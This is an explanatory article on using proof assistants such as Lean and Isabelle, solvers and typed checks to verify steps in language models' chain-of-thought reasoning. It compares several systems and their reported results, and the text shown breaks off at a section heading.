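# Formal verification of AI reasoning steps

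## What does it mean for a machine to check a step of reasoning?

Formal verification means using logic and a computer to prove claims stated in precise mathematical terms. The idea goes back to the 1960s, when Tony Hoare and Edsger Dijkstra developed logical methods for reasoning about programs (Tan, 2026, *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference*). Engineers now use it on software and hardware, and mathematicians use it on theorems. More recently, researchers have applied it to the chain of thought, the reasoning text that a language model (a program trained on large amounts of text to predict what comes next) writes before its answer. A chain of thought reads like an argument, so a program might be able to find the steps that don't follow.

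Suppose someone asks a model whether 12 biscuits can be shared equally among 4 children with none left over. The model writes: "Every number divisible by 4 is even. 12 is even. So 12 is divisible by 4, and the answer is yes." The answer and both premises are correct, but the inference is invalid. Not every even number is divisible by 4, and the same argument with 14 in place of 12 would give a false answer. Logicians call this mistake affirming the consequent.

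Estimates of how often models reach a right answer with a wrong step vary a good deal between studies. For *ProcessBench* (2024), a test set of model-written solutions to mathematics problems, annotators found a wrong step in 3.5% of the right-answer solutions on GSM8K (a set of school word problems), 32.2% on the harder OlympiadBench and 51.8% on Omni-MATH, another hard set. In *FAPO*, Ding, Zhang and colleagues (2025) had one language model judge the correct answers of three others, and the share was 20% to 40%. In *When Small Models Are Right for Wrong Reasons* (2026), the share for three small models is 50% to 69% over three tasks, and 44% to 63% on GSM8K alone.

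Estimates for the same school problems therefore differ, at 3.5% and around half. Differences between the models may explain some of the gap, but I suspect differences in scoring explain more. The 2026 figure counts every answer whose reasoning falls below 0.8 on the paper's own score, and Ding and colleagues noticed that several models, as judges, flag trivial issues such as an unsimplified fraction. A large part of the appeal of a formal check is that it applies one criterion, written down beforehand, to every step, whereas a model that grades reasoning uses its own standard for what counts as a flaw.

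Even with a fixed criterion, the biscuit answer raises three separate questions. The first is validity, whether the conclusion follows from the premises and earlier steps it relies on. Here it doesn't. The second is whether the step has been translated correctly. Before a program can check the step, a person or a model has to rewrite it in a formal language (formalisation, or autoformalisation when a model does it), and the formal version may not mean the same thing as the original. If the translator renders "divisible by 4" as "divisible by 2", the step becomes "12 is even, so 12 is even", and any checker will pass it. The third is faithfulness, whether the written step played a part in producing the answer. The model may have recalled that 4 × 3 = 12 and written the sentences about even numbers without using them.

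Validity and faithfulness are independent. A model that relied on the bad rule would also answer yes for 14 biscuits, so its trace would be faithful but invalid. A model that recalled the answer but printed a correct derivation would leave a valid but unfaithful trace. *Typed Chain-of-Thought* (Perrier, 2025) cites studies suggesting that written reasoning may not reflect what the model computed.

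### Propositions as types

The most developed methods for checking validity come from type theory. A type specifies what kind of thing an expression is and which operations accept it. The number 7 is a natural number, "seven" in quotation marks is a piece of text, and a function that adds one to a natural number accepts 7 but not "seven". This example comes from a textbook for Lean, a programming language and proof assistant in which people write proofs as code and the machine checks them. When a user passes text to the function, Lean reports an "application type mismatch" and prints the argument's type beside the type the function expects.

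Under the Curry-Howard correspondence, a proposition is a type, and the things of that type are its proofs. The Lean project's tutorial *Theorem Proving in Lean 4* introduces the idea through two rules about implication. The first, modus ponens, takes a proof of "P implies Q" and a proof of P, and returns a proof of Q. Under the second, anyone who can build a proof of Q by assuming P has proved "P implies Q". Together, these rules make a proof of the implication behave exactly like a function that turns proofs of P into proofs of Q. Lean therefore has no separate notion of implication and uses its function notation, P → Q, for both. The notation t : P means that t is a proof of P.

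The other connectives work the same way. A proof of "P and Q" is like a pair, with a proof of P in one slot and a proof of Q in the other, so proving "Q and P" from it means swapping the slots. A proof of "P or Q" is a proof of one of the two, with a tag for which. "Not P" is a function from proofs of P to proofs of False, the proposition that has no proof. As Perrier explains, the correspondence also covers "for all" and "there exists". A proof of a "for all" statement is a function that takes any object and returns a proof about that object. A proof of a "there exists" statement is an object together with a proof that it has the stated property.

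Here is modus ponens in Lean:

```lean
example (P Q : Prop) (h : P → Q) (hp : P) : Q := h hp
```

The brackets list what the proof may use. P and Q are propositions, h is a proof that P implies Q, and hp is a proof of P. The claim, Q, follows the colon, and its proof follows the :=. Since h is a function that takes a proof of P, applying it to hp gives the term "h hp", which has type Q. The machine checks the proof by checking that the term has that type.

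The biscuit inference has the same h but starts from Q:

```lean
example (P Q : Prop) (h : P → Q) (hq : Q) : P := h hq
```

Lean stops here with a type mismatch, the same kind of error as adding one to the word "seven". The argument hq has type Q, but h takes an argument of type P.

A failed attempt to prove P from h : P → Q and hq : Q shows only that the attempted term is not a proof. In this case, no other term works either. Suppose a term could turn any h : P → Q and hq : Q into a proof of P. Let P be False and Q be True. Both False → True and True have proofs, so the term would yield a proof of False. According to the Lean reference manual, no proof of False exists in Lean's core theory unless someone adds an axiom.

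The bad inference is harder to catch with actual numbers. Let P be "4 divides 12" and Q be "2 divides 12". Lean still rejects "h hq", but P is now true, and Lean immediately accepts a different proof of it based on 4 × 3 = 12. Someone who uses Lean to check only whether 12 is divisible by 4 will get a yes and miss the bad inference. To catch it, the check must allow the step to use only the premises that the model cited. Much of the difficulty in checking chains of thought is deciding what each step may use.

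Lean's kernel also treats any two proofs of the same proposition p as equal, a rule called proof irrelevance. According to the tutorial, proofs "carry no information beyond the fact that p is true". This suits mathematics well, but it means that the existence of a formal proof doesn't show whether a model's stated reasoning is faithful to how it arrived at its answer.

### Tactics, elaboration, kernel

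Few people write long proofs as bare terms. They use tactics, commands that build part of a proof by changing the goals still to be proved. The modus ponens example looks like this with tactics:

```lean
example (P Q : Prop) (h : P → Q) (hp : P) : Q := by
  apply h
  exact hp
```

The proof starts with one goal, Q, and with h and hp available. The command "apply h" works backwards. Since h yields Q from P, it is enough to prove P, so the goal becomes P. Then "exact hp" supplies a proof of P, and no goals remain. *Translating Informal Proofs into Formal Proofs Using a Chain of States* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2025) describes any tactic proof as a sequence of states, in which each tactic turns one state into the next until no goals are left. It also notes that informal proofs leave out small steps that Lean requires. On the biscuit inference, "apply h" fails on the first line because the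 goal is P and h yields only Q.

Lean then elaborates the file, filling in whatever the author left implicit and translating the result, including tactics, into terms of a much simpler core language. The university lecture *Introduction to Lean* proves modus ponens directly and with tactics, then prints the tactic proof, which contains the same function application as the direct one. Finally, the kernel, a small program that only does type checking in the core language, checks the term. Several people have written independent kernels for cross-checking, including Carneiro (2024) in *Lean4Lean*.

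Tactics can be complex programs with bugs. According to the Lean manual's chapter on tactics, the worst a buggy tactic can do is cause a confusing error message, because the kernel checks whatever it produces. This also makes proof assistants attractive for use with language models, since a model's proofs can be unreliable, even guesses, as long as the kernel must accept each one.

A solver, such as Z3 or Prover9, is a program that decides automatically whether formulas follow from others or contradict them, so nobody has to write a proof. To test a step, one typically gives the solver the premises and the negation of the conclusion and asks whether they can all be true at once. If they can't, the step is valid. For the biscuit inference, the formulas are "P implies Q", Q, and "not P", which are all true when P is false and Q is true. The solver returns that assignment as a counterexample.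 Unlike Lean's type mismatch, the counterexample shows both that the step is invalid and how it fails.

The introduction to the Lean tutorial describes automated systems as built for power and efficiency, often at the expense of guaranteed soundness, whereas interactive provers require a justification for every step down to the axioms. A solver may also run out of time without an answer, especially with richer logics. Tan describes a middle ground in verification languages such as Dafny and Verus, which pass the routine logic to automated solvers and rely on the programmer's help for the rest. More automation makes proofs faster to write but limits what they can express.

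### What a passed check delivers

According to the Lean manual's page on validating proofs, when Lean accepts a theorem, its kernel has accepted a proof that the statement follows from the definitions, theorems and axioms in the file and its imports. The page distinguishes whether a theorem has a valid proof from what its statement means. Tan notes that if a software specification is subtly wrong, the proof succeeds and the bug remains.

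A check also does not establish that the premises are true. "Every number divisible by 4 is odd; 12 is divisible by 4; so 12 is odd" is a valid argument, and Lean will accept it if the first statement is given as a hypothesis. In a more extreme example, the tutorial declares as an axiom that False has a proof, then proves in one line that 1 = 0. Lean accepts this because anything follows from a contradiction. The same can happen without such an axiom when a model translates a word problem into formal premises and two of them conflict. Every conclusion then has a proof, including the wrong ones, and a checker that tests only validity will accept them all.

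A valid step may be useless. *Process-Verified Reinforcement Learning for Theorem Proving via Lean* (Kim and Yun, 2026) treats a tactic that raises no error as locally sound, even if the proof fails because later tactics break or some goal stays open. A model could produce many such steps without ever reaching the answer.

### Rewards and votes

The difference between right answers and valid steps matters most when people train models. In reinforcement learning, a model tries many solutions to a problem, and training makes the rewarded ones more likely. An outcome reward depends only on the final answer. In Ding and colleagues' version, a solution gets 1 if its answer matches the reference and −1 otherwise, so the biscuit fallacy gets the same reward as a flawless derivation. When they trained a mathematics model this way, its accuracy rose steadily, but the share of its correct answers that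 had flawed reasoning stayed at around 30%.

A process reward requires a grade for each individual step. Human annotators or another model can do the grading, and Kim and Yun use Lean. If the whole proof passes, every tactic gets full marks. If it fails, the tactics before the first error get one score and the rest get another.

Self-consistency needs no training. The user asks the model the same question several times, with some randomness in the sampling, and takes the most common answer. In the standard form that Perrier describes, every run's answer counts as a vote, whatever its reasoning. On the 14-biscuit question, three runs that commit the fallacy would outvote two that divide carefully.

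## How can a sentence of reasoning be given a type?

Perrier proposed Proof-Carrying Chain-of-Thought in October 2025 as a way to keep bad reasoning from winning a vote among a model's runs. The model writes its steps in a restricted form, and a program assigns a type to each value and tests whether each operation accepts the values it receives. Only runs that do well enough on these tests get a certificate and count in the vote.

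### Types and rules

The type system is small because it targets the arithmetic in GSM8K. It has natural numbers, integers, rational numbers, and tuples for operations that handle several values at once. Every natural number also counts as an integer, and every integer as a rational. Each number also has a unit, such as count or usd (US dollars). Numbers must have the same unit to be added, multiplying by a dollar amount gives dollars, and the system forbids dividing by a dollar amount.

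Every step has to fit one of a handful of rule schemas, which are templates with fixed input and output types. These are the main ones:

```
Extract-Number : String → ℚ
Compute-Add    : ℚ × ℚ → ℚ
Compute-Mul    : ℚ × ℚ → ℚ
Assume         : Proposition → Hypothesis
Therefore      : ℚ → Answer
```

The symbol ℚ stands for the rational numbers. Extract-Number takes a piece of text and returns a number, Compute-Add takes two numbers and returns one, and Therefore turns a number into the final answer.

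None of these rules applies to an ordinary English sentence. "A raspberry bush has 6 clusters of 20 fruit" has no type until someone restates it. In Perrier's system, GPT-5, the OpenAI model that solves the problem, also restates the sentences. It is prompted to write lines such as "Compute-Add: 6+7=13", and simple text patterns match each line to a schema, with GPT-5 as a fallback. In the core pipeline, GPT-5 writes the whole solution as a short program that lists premises, operations and an answer, and a fixed routine prints that program as a readable derivation.

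The types are also much weaker than the ones Lean uses for proofs. Two lines of Lean show the difference:

```lean
example : 6 * 20 = 120 := rfl
example : Nat := 110
```

In the line that ends in rfl, the type is the equation itself, and rfl proves it because both sides compute to the same number. If the equation gave 110 as the result, it would have no proof. Any natural number, including 110, has type Nat. Perrier's compute rules return values of type ℚ, which likewise allows any rational number. Read as a proposition, ℚ means only that a rational number exists. A step that claims 6 × 20 = 110 is therefore well typed under these rules, and a separate arithmetic check has to catch the error.

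### The graph and the gates

The program arranges each run as a graph with two kinds of node. Statement nodes hold typed values, such as 120 with the unit count, and rule nodes hold operations, such as one use of Compute-Mul. Edges lead from the inputs to the operation and from the operation to its result. Perrier computes five measures from this graph:

- Coverage is the share of steps that the program managed to type and place in the graph.
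- The evidence validity rate is the share of rule applications whose preconditions hold, for example that an addition has two numbers to add.
- The unit validity ratio is the share of arithmetic operations with consistent units.
- Path existence is 1 if a typed path leads from the premises to the answer, and 0 otherwise.
- Minimal path size is the length of the shortest such path.

A gate is a set of thresholds on these measures. The relaxed gate requires a path and an evidence validity rate of at least 0.30. In the version used for the reported results, the strict gate requires a path, evidence and unit validity rates of at least 0.80, and "numeric consistency", which presumably means that each stated result matches its operation. Elsewhere in the paper, Perrier sets the strict gate's evidence threshold at 0.50 and omits numeric consistency.

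A Lean proof fails if a single step fails, but the thresholds for a certificate allow some errors. For example, a run with five arithmetic operations and one unit error has a unit validity ratio of 0.80, which is enough to pass the strict gate.

After the gate, the system takes the most common answer among the certified runs. It abstains if a question has no certified run.

### The raspberry problem

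Perrier's worked example is a GSM8K question about a raspberry bush. The bush has 6 clusters, each with 20 fruit, plus 67 single fruit, and the question asks for the total. GPT-5's program, as a derivation, comes to this:

```
v1 = 6   [count]
v2 = 20  [count]
v3 = 67  [count]
t1 = v1 × v2 = 120  [count]
t2 = t1 + v3 = 187  [count]
Therefore: 187
```

Both operations have two numeric inputs, so coverage and evidence validity are 1.0. Multiplying or adding two counts gives a count, so unit validity is also 1.0. A path of two operations connects the premises to the answer. The run passes both gates, and 187 is correct.

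Now suppose the model misreads the question and adds everything up:

```
t1 = v1 + v2 = 26  [count]
t2 = t1 + v3 = 93  [count]
Therefore: 93
```

Every measure comes out the same. Both additions have two numeric inputs, all the units are counts, the path has two operations, and the arithmetic is right. The wrong answer passes the strict gate with a perfect score because the type system does not record that 6 is the number of clusters and 20 is the number of fruit in each cluster.

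Physicists know this limitation from dimensional analysis, the practice of checking that the units on both sides of an equation agree. As *Sensemaking of physics equations* (2026) explains, matching units are necessary for a plausible equation but not sufficient, and the check cannot catch errors in pure numbers such as 4π. When every quantity in a word problem is a count, the check misses errors in the whole problem for the same reason.

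Finer units would help. Roy and Roth (2016), in *Unit Dependency Graph and its Application to Arithmetic Word Problem Solving*, gave rates their own units, such as "flowers per bouquet". On the bush, 20 would be fruit per cluster, so 6 clusters times 20 fruit per cluster gives 120 fruit, while 6 + 20 mixes units. They also had a rule against this mistake. If a number is a rate and the question doesn't ask for a rate, that number can't reach the answer through additions and subtractions alone. The rule rejects 6 + 20 + 67, though 6 × 20 − 67 = 53 would still pass. This approach requires working out which numbers are rates. Roy and Roth trained classifiers for this, and their best version scored 73.6% at predicting the unit relations on their main set of 831 problems. Even so, the extra unit information cut their solver's errors by more than 10%.

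Labelling errors can also make a type check reject good reasoning. In Perrier's second example, Joseph spent $500 in May and $60 less in June, and the question asks for the total. The program correctly computes 500 − 60 = 440 and 500 + 440 = 940, but it labels the 60 as a count instead of dollars. Only one of the two operations then has consistent units, so the ratio is 0.5 and the strict gate rejects the run. Only the label was wrong, but Perrier presents this as a semantically invalid operation that the units exposed. The example also conflicts with Perrier's description of the graph, which should leave out any step that fails its type check. Here the failed step still counts towards coverage and is on the path to the answer.

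The unit rules can reject correct arithmetic even when the labels are right. For example, finding how many $3 notebooks $12 will buy means dividing dollars by dollars, which the rules forbid.

The types catch a narrow range of errors, such as adding dollars to fruit, leaving out an operation's input, or giving an answer unconnected to the premises. They miss a wrong choice of operation whenever the units fit.

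### How much of the gain comes from types?

Perrier tested the method on 199 GSM8K questions, with three samples from GPT-5 per question. A baseline that answered without any reasoning got 19.6% right. Certified voting got 69.8% with the relaxed gate and 54.3% with the strict one. Of the individual runs that the relaxed gate accepted, 87.2% had the right answer, compared with 40.9% of those it rejected.

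The 50-point gain over the answer-only baseline combines the effects of two changes, because the certified runs both wrote out their steps and were type-checked. Perrier's list of notebook cells also includes baselines with ordinary chain of thought and ordinary self-consistency, but the paper's results don't compare the certified runs with them.

We can use the run table to roughly separate the effect of writing out the steps from that of certification and voting. The relaxed gate accepted 586 runs, of which 511 were right, and rejected 614, of which 251 were right. So 762 of the 1,200 runs, or 63.5%, were right before the gate removed any. That is about 44 points above the baseline, which leaves about 6 points for certification and voting. The comparison is loose because one figure scores runs and the other scores votes, but it suggests that most of the gain came from writing out the steps.

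Experiments without any type checks show gaps of a similar size. In *Triggering Chain-of-Thought via Latent Feature Interventions in Large Language Models* (2026), a small reasoning model scored 36.8% on GSM8K when it answered directly and 77.4% when it wrote out its reasoning. *Answer First, Reason Later* (2026) tested a diffusion language model, which can fill in its text out of order, on 247 GSM8K questions. The model scored 45.7% when it answered directly and between 72.9% and 87.4% when the prompt asked for steps, depending on the order in which it filled in the text.

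A score of 69.8% is also low by the standards of recent models. In *GSM-SEM* (2026), nine models averaged about 90% on GSM8K questions with ordinary prompts. In *Constraints-of-Thought* (2025), GPT-4.1, which is older than GPT-5, reached 96.2% with a structured search.

Part of the explanation is that abstentions count as errors. Only 140 of the 199 questions had a run that passed the relaxed gate, so the score could not exceed 70.4%. The reported 69.8% is 139 questions, so the system got all but one of its answers right. With the strict gate, it answered 112 questions and got 108 right. On that reading, the gate is useful because it makes the system abstain where it would likely have been wrong, which is a different benefit from the one the headline suggests. However, 139 correct answers out of 140 is a little hard to reconcile with the 75 wrong runs that the relaxed gate let through, since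 nearly all of them would have had to be outvoted.

The numbers are also inconsistent. Three samples on 199 questions make 597 runs, not 1,200, and the 140 questions with an accepted run could have at most 420 accepted runs, not 586. The run table must cover more runs than the accuracy table, or different ones, and Perrier doesn't explain which.

Perrier's ablations, which remove one part of the method at a time, are the best evidence that types matter, but they conflict with the run table. Accuracy fell to 41.2% without type checking, to 52.3% without the path requirement, and to 48.9% with a rigid output grammar. It fell to 35.7% when every run voted, certified or not. With three runs per question, at most one run can be right when the vote gives a wrong answer. A voting accuracy of 35.7% therefore means that at most about 57% of runs were right. The run table reports 63.5%, so the two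 figures can't describe the same set of three-sample runs.

I'd still take the 46-point gap between accepted and rejected runs seriously, but it is less clear what it measures. Perrier mentions that GPT-5's outputs were often truncated, and a truncated program is likely to fail the gate and to have a wrong answer, whatever the quality of the reasoning. The gate also rejects many correct runs, with a third failing the relaxed version and 38% failing the strict one. Perrier estimates that only 40% to 60% of correct answers have a complete typed derivation, and attributes this limit to implicit steps, common-sense jumps and computation that doesn't break down into parts. Perrier also measured how well the programs match the model's prose, which bears on faithfulness rather than validity.

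A later experiment included the kind of control that this one lacks. In *Typed Inference Dynamics*, slides for a workshop at the machine-learning conference ICML, Mashayekhi (2026) had a helper model propose typed changes to a record of solution paths, constraints and subgoals. A program accepted or rejected each change, and a solver model then worked from the updated record. A 14-billion-parameter solver answered 59 of 134 hard competition problems correctly, up from 36. A separate comparison on the same problems used a control with a lighter schema and about the same amount of compute, and the typed version's advantage shrank to 0.8 percentage points, or one problem. Mashayekhi notes that the program checks form and consistency with the record, "not mathematical truth".

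### VeryTrace: checking what a program can check

*VeryTrace* (Zhong, Tanriverdi and colleagues, 2026), a paper at another ICML workshop, compiles a model's ordinary prose reasoning into a small formal language. One model call reads only the problem and lists the starting facts, standing assumptions and constraints. Another call then reads the reasoning and translates it. The calls are separate because a translator that has seen the reasoning might leave out a constraint that the reasoning breaks.

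Each translated step is one of four kinds. A COMPUTE step contains an executable expression, an ASSUME step brings in a premise from the problem, a DEDUCE step draws a logical inference, and a CONCLUDE step gives the answer. Steps refer to their premises by label and update a state, which is a list of variables with their current values. Simplified, the raspberry solution would look like this:

```
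fact_1:  6 clusters with 20 fruit in each
fact_2:  67 scattered fruit
step_1:  COMPUTE clustered = 6 * 20        from fact_1
         update: clustered = 120
step_2:  COMPUTE total = clustered + 67    from step_1, fact_2
         update: total = 187
```

A program then checks that every step has the fields it needs and that its premises come from earlier in the trace. It runs each expression and compares the result with the stated update, so a step with the expression "6 * 20" and the update 110 fails. If the translator has written a constraint as an expression, such as a forbidden position for a robot, the program tests it against every state.

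Models do the remaining checks. An audit model judges whether constraints stated only in words are met, whether an assumption fits the problem, whether a deduction follows from its premises, and whether the conclusion follows from the earlier claims. Each deduction has to name a schema (modus ponens, conjunction, transitivity or a catch-all called direct deduction). If the biscuit inference is labeled modus ponens, the translator has to fill in "12 is divisible by 4" as the condition that holds, although the trace established only that 12 is even. The schema makes the mismatch visible, but a model still has to detect it.

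This design can miss the 93-raspberry mistake. The COMPUTE check confirms that 6 + 20 + 67 is 93 but doesn't test whether the step should add 6 to 20. The audit of the conclusion treats earlier claims as valid, so if one of them is "the total is 93", the answer follows. The design is most likely to catch the error if the translator writes a DEDUCE step that records the decision to add, because the audit model would then have to judge that decision. Even with the two-stage split, a convenient false assumption can enter the list, because the translator's prompt tells it to add any further assumptions that the reasoning relies on.

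The table compares what the program catches in each system, leaving aside what a model might notice.

| Error in the trace | Perrier | Zhong and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| 6 × 20 = 110 | Caught by the strict gate only | Caught |
| Dollars added to a count | Caught, but only the strict gate acts on it | No rule for units |
| A step uses a result that no earlier step produced | Lowers evidence validity and may break the path | Caught |
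| A robot enters a forbidden cell | No rule | Caught if the constraint is an expression |
| "12 is even, so 12 is divisible by 4" | No rule | Left to a model |
| 6 + 20 + 67 = 93 | Missed | Missed |

When a check fails, VeryTrace sends the model a message that locates the error, and the model tries again, up to five times. Zhong and colleagues tested this on the AIME 2025 mathematics competition, on planning a robot's route through a grid, and on CLUTRR, a set of questions about family relationships in short stories. The fairest comparison uses Qwen3-Next-80B-Thinking, because that model also does VeryTrace's translating and auditing. With weaker models, some of the gain could come from the stronger model's feedback. In the table, Chain-of-Verification has the model write questions to check its own draft, and Natural Program has it check deductive steps against their premises.

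| Method | AIME 2025 (%) | Robot planning (%) | CLUTRR (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chain of thought alone | 83.3 | 60.3 | 36.0 |
| Chain-of-Verification | 86.7 | 70.0 | 70.3 |
| Natural Program | 83.3 | 68.3 | 58.3 |
| VeryTrace | 90.0 | 89.3 | 70.0 |

The planning result has the strongest support, with 300 trials. AIME 2025 has only 30 problems, and VeryTrace solved one more than Chain-of-Verification and two more than plain chain of thought. On CLUTRR, which requires almost no computation, VeryTrace and Chain-of-Verification did equally well. The program could also handle a larger share of the checks on AIME (80.7% of computation checks and 10.8% of constraint checks) than on CLUTRR (2.8% and 0.8%).

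Zhong and colleagues also tested a version in which models, instead of programs, did the constraint and computation checks. It scored 83.3% on AIME, solving two fewer problems than the version with program checks. On planning, it scored one point higher on small grids, seven lower on medium ones and five lower on large ones. It averaged about 87% across the three sizes, compared with 60% for plain chain of thought. Running the checks by program helps on longer tasks, but most of the improvement in planning seems to come from the structured format, the audits and the chance to try again.

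As a standalone checker on the GSM8K part of ProcessBench, VeryTrace accepted 9.7% of flawed solutions and rejected 11.4% of sound ones. GSM8K problems are fairly easy for a method built around arithmetic. Zhong and colleagues say that relying on a model to judge deductive steps is a limitation, since it adds cost and can make the verdict vary between runs. They suggest handing more of those steps to solvers or to provers like Lean.

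## How are steps in mathematics translated into Lean and proved?

Checking deductive steps in Lean works best in mathematics, because Lean's main library, Mathlib, already defines many of the objects in school and university problems. Systems that check a mathematical chain of thought in Lean follow roughly the same procedure. A program splits the text into steps. A language model rewrites each step as a Lean theorem, with the earlier facts as hypotheses and the step's claim as the conclusion. Lean compiles the theorem with its proof left open, which shows only that the statement is well formed. A prover, usually another language model, then searches for a proof, and the program turns the result into a verdict.

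Suppose a model has established that x² = 9, where x is a real number, and continues "so x = 3". The theorem for this step is:

```lean
theorem step (x : ℝ) (h : x ^ 2 = 9) : x = 3 := by
  sorry
```

The word sorry stands in for the missing proof. A prover will never find one, because the statement is false when x is −3. But a prover that looks only for proofs can't report that the statement is false, only that it found nothing. To get a definite answer, it has to prove the negation:

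```lean
example : ¬ ∀ x : ℝ, x ^ 2 = 9 → x = 3 := by
  intro h
  have h3 : (-3 : ℝ) = 3 := h (-3) (by norm_num)
  norm_num at h3
```

Here h is the assumption that the step holds for every real number, and "h (-3)" applies it to −3. The arithmetic tactic norm_num confirms that (−3)² = 9, so h yields −3 = 3. That equation is false, which proves the negation.

To refute a statement, a prover has to prove the negation of the whole statement. Given x² = 9 as a hypothesis, it can prove neither x = 3 nor x ≠ 3, since x could be 3 or −3. *FaithformBench* (Cornish, Ghinassi and colleagues, 2026), which tests models that translate reasoning steps into Lean, therefore refutes a statement by finding values that make its premises true and its conclusion false.

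Lean's kernel checks a refutation like any other proof, so a successful refutation shows that the Lean statement is false. Failure to find a proof is much weaker evidence because it has several possible causes. The step may be wrong, or it may be right but too hard for the prover within its limits. No program can settle every mathematical statement. The translator may also have left out a fact that the step needs. For example, if the original problem said that x is positive, the step is valid, but the theorem above cannot be proved without the hypothesis 0 < x.

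Even a refutation applies only to the Lean statement. In the theorem above, x = −3 is a counterexample whatever the original problem said about x. Translation can also hide an error, because the wrong step becomes provable if the translator declares x as a natural number. Cornish and colleagues found that translators trained for the task often repair wrong steps in similar ways.

A proof can also be misleading, because a prover can prove a step's conclusion without using its hypothesis, as in the biscuit example. The systems described below accept any proof they can find, so a proved step may still have been reached by a bad argument.

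### Filtering solutions with Isabelle

In *Don't Trust*, Zhou, Staats and colleagues (2024) used Isabelle, another proof assistant, to improve on self-consistency. For each problem, they sampled 64 solutions from Minerva, a Google language model for mathematics. They added each solution's answer to the question to make a claim that Isabelle could test. For example, "How many dromedaries are there?" became an instruction to show that there are 56.

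A language model translated the claim into Isabelle. It then translated the solution into a proof sketch with the main steps but not the small justifications between them. Isabelle's automated tools tried to fill each gap. The final answer was the most common one among the solutions that passed, or among all 64 solutions if none passed.

One of their examples, similar to the x² = 9 example, is to find the positive roots of x² − 4 = 0. One solution ends with x = ±2. The Isabelle statement is that x² − 4 = 0 and x > 0 hold exactly when x is one of the proposed answers. Since −2 isn't positive, the proof fails. If the translator had dropped the word "positive", the wrong answer would have passed.

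Zhou and colleagues added two filters to catch bad translations. One replaces the conclusion with False and runs the prover again. If the prover succeeds, the hypotheses contradict each other, so the system discards the statement. The other filter has a language model judge whether the formal statement matches the problem.

On GSM8K, the 62-billion-parameter Minerva solved 48.6% of problems with one solution each and 67.2% with a majority vote over 64 solutions. Voting only among verified solutions raised this to 71.4%. Using GPT-3.5 instead of Minerva to translate the problem statements raised it to 79.4% with the same solutions, a larger gain than the original check had produced. The smallest Minerva gained the most, from 27.7% to 48.4%, while the largest went from 75.6% to 78.8%.

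Much of the benefit came from checking answers instead of steps. On number theory problems, the majority vote scored 23.7%, the full method scored 31.9%, and the method without proof sketches, where Isabelle's tools had to prove the answer directly, scored 29.2%. On algebra, the full method beat the majority vote by only one point, and that gain disappeared without the sketches.

The method also takes a lot of computation. Zhou and colleagues translated every solution ten times, producing 640 formal statements per problem. *FANS* (2025) later selected answers in a similar way, translating questions and model-written answers into Lean 4 statements to prove.

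### Safe: a verdict for each step

*Safe* (Liu, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) introduces a system of the same name that checks individual steps instead of whole solutions. The system samples five solutions and uses a language model to split each into steps. GPT-4o then reads the question and the steps so far, and either writes a Lean theorem that would support the latest step or answers that the step needs no check. Its instructions let it skip simple, intuitive steps but require a theorem for every numerical operation and any leap that might hide an error.

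In one example, a shirt costs $14.40 after a 60% discount, and the step claims that the original price was $36. The theorem has two hypotheses, that the sale price is 14.40 and that it equals 0.4 times the original price. Lean confirms that the original price must then be 36. But the proof doesn't test whether "60% off" means a factor of 0.4, because that is a hypothesis. A misreading like the one behind the 93 raspberries could also enter a proof as a hypothesis.

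Each step gets one of four verdicts:

- No check needed, for example because the step only repeats or summarises earlier ones.
- Translation failed, after up to three attempts. Geometry and combinatorics are often hard to express in Lean.
- Proved, if the prover, DeepSeek-Prover-V1.5, finds a proof within 16 attempts.
- Not proved, if it doesn't.

Safe never tries to prove the negation of a step, so it has no verdict for refuted steps. A false step such as "x² = 9, so x = 3" would get the same verdict as a true step that was too hard for the prover.

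Liu and colleagues therefore don't reject a solution over a single unproved step. They train an LSTM, a small neural network that processes sequences, to predict from the sequence of verdicts whether the solution's final answer is right. The network isn't given the text of the steps. About 2,000 solutions to 500 problems were enough to train it.

Safe combines this score with one from a process reward model, a language model trained to score steps by how likely they are to lead to a right answer. It takes a weighted product of the two, so a very low score from either source makes the combined score low, and it returns the solution with the highest combined score. The choice among solutions therefore depends on learned predictions about answers, even though each proof is certain.

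To measure how often the steps can be proved, Liu and colleagues ran the translator on solutions that Llama 3.1, an open model from Meta, wrote for 500 problems from MATH, a set of high-school competition problems. Of 43,652 steps, 30,809 (70.6%, though the paper gives 72.2%) became valid Lean statements, which make up the FormalStep dataset. The prover proved 25,017 of these statements (81.2%), or 57% of all the steps. It did worst on geometry, at 72.3%.

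In the same data, 56.7% of proved steps and 40.4% of unproved steps came from solutions with a correct final answer. The difference is small partly because a wrong solution can contain many correct steps, but a failed proof search clearly isn't enough to show that a solution is wrong.

The next table gives Safe's accuracy, in per cent, on MATH-500 (500 problems from MATH), GSM8K, and CollegeMath (college-level problems). Math-Shepherd is a process reward model that chooses among the five solutions without Lean. "Verdicts only" uses the LSTM's score alone, and the last column gives the share of problems for which at least one of the five solutions was right.

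| Model | Benchmark | One solution | Majority of five | Math-Shepherd | Verdicts only | Safe | Any of five right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 | MATH-500 | 49.1 | 50.5 | 58.1 | 55.1 | 60.0 | 70.8 |
| | GSM8K | 85.4 | 87.8 | 90.2 | 88.7 | 90.8 | 95.5 |
| | CollegeMath | 52.6 | 54.3 | 58.3 | 55.9 | 59.0 | 72.3 |
| Llama 3.0 | MATH-500 | 26.1 | 24.8 | 34.7 | 33.0 | 36.3 | 48.9 |
| | GSM8K | 79.9 | 80.7 | 86.4 | 84.3 | 87.4 | 92.5 |
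| | CollegeMath | 31.3 | 29.6 | 40.4 | 36.6 | 43.4 | 52.9 |
| GPT-4o | MATH-500 | 76.9 | 78.9 | 79.8 | 78.9 | 80.4 | 87.8 |
| | GSM8K | 95.0 | 95.7 | 95.8 | 95.5 | 96.0 | 97.0 |
| | CollegeMath | 73.4 | 73.9 | 73.5 | 73.8 | 74.2 | 81.5 |
| DeepSeek-Math | MATH-500 | 40.8 | 39.3 | 49.7 | 48.2 | 52.4 | 62.6 |
| | GSM8K | 80.1 | 81.7 | 87.1 | 83.3 | 87.6 | 92.1 |
| | CollegeMath | 48.4 | 48.7 | 55.0 | 51.1 | 55.4 | 67.1 |

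Safe beats a single solution in every comparison, by up to about 12 points. Its lead over Math-Shepherd is 0.2 to 3.0 points, averaging about 1.2, so a scoring model could have supplied most of the gain without Lean. Combining any two scores might also work better than using one, so Liu and colleagues paired Math-Shepherd with a model that scores whole solutions and tested the pair on MATH-500. Safe still beat the pair, by 0.4 to 0.7 points for three of the models and by 2.3 for DeepSeek-Math. Lean's verdicts seem to add something, but for most models only a few problems in 500.

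Although its only input is the verdicts, the small network outperformed the majority vote on MATH-500 for three of the four models and tied with it on GPT-4o.

### HERMES: checking while the model reasons
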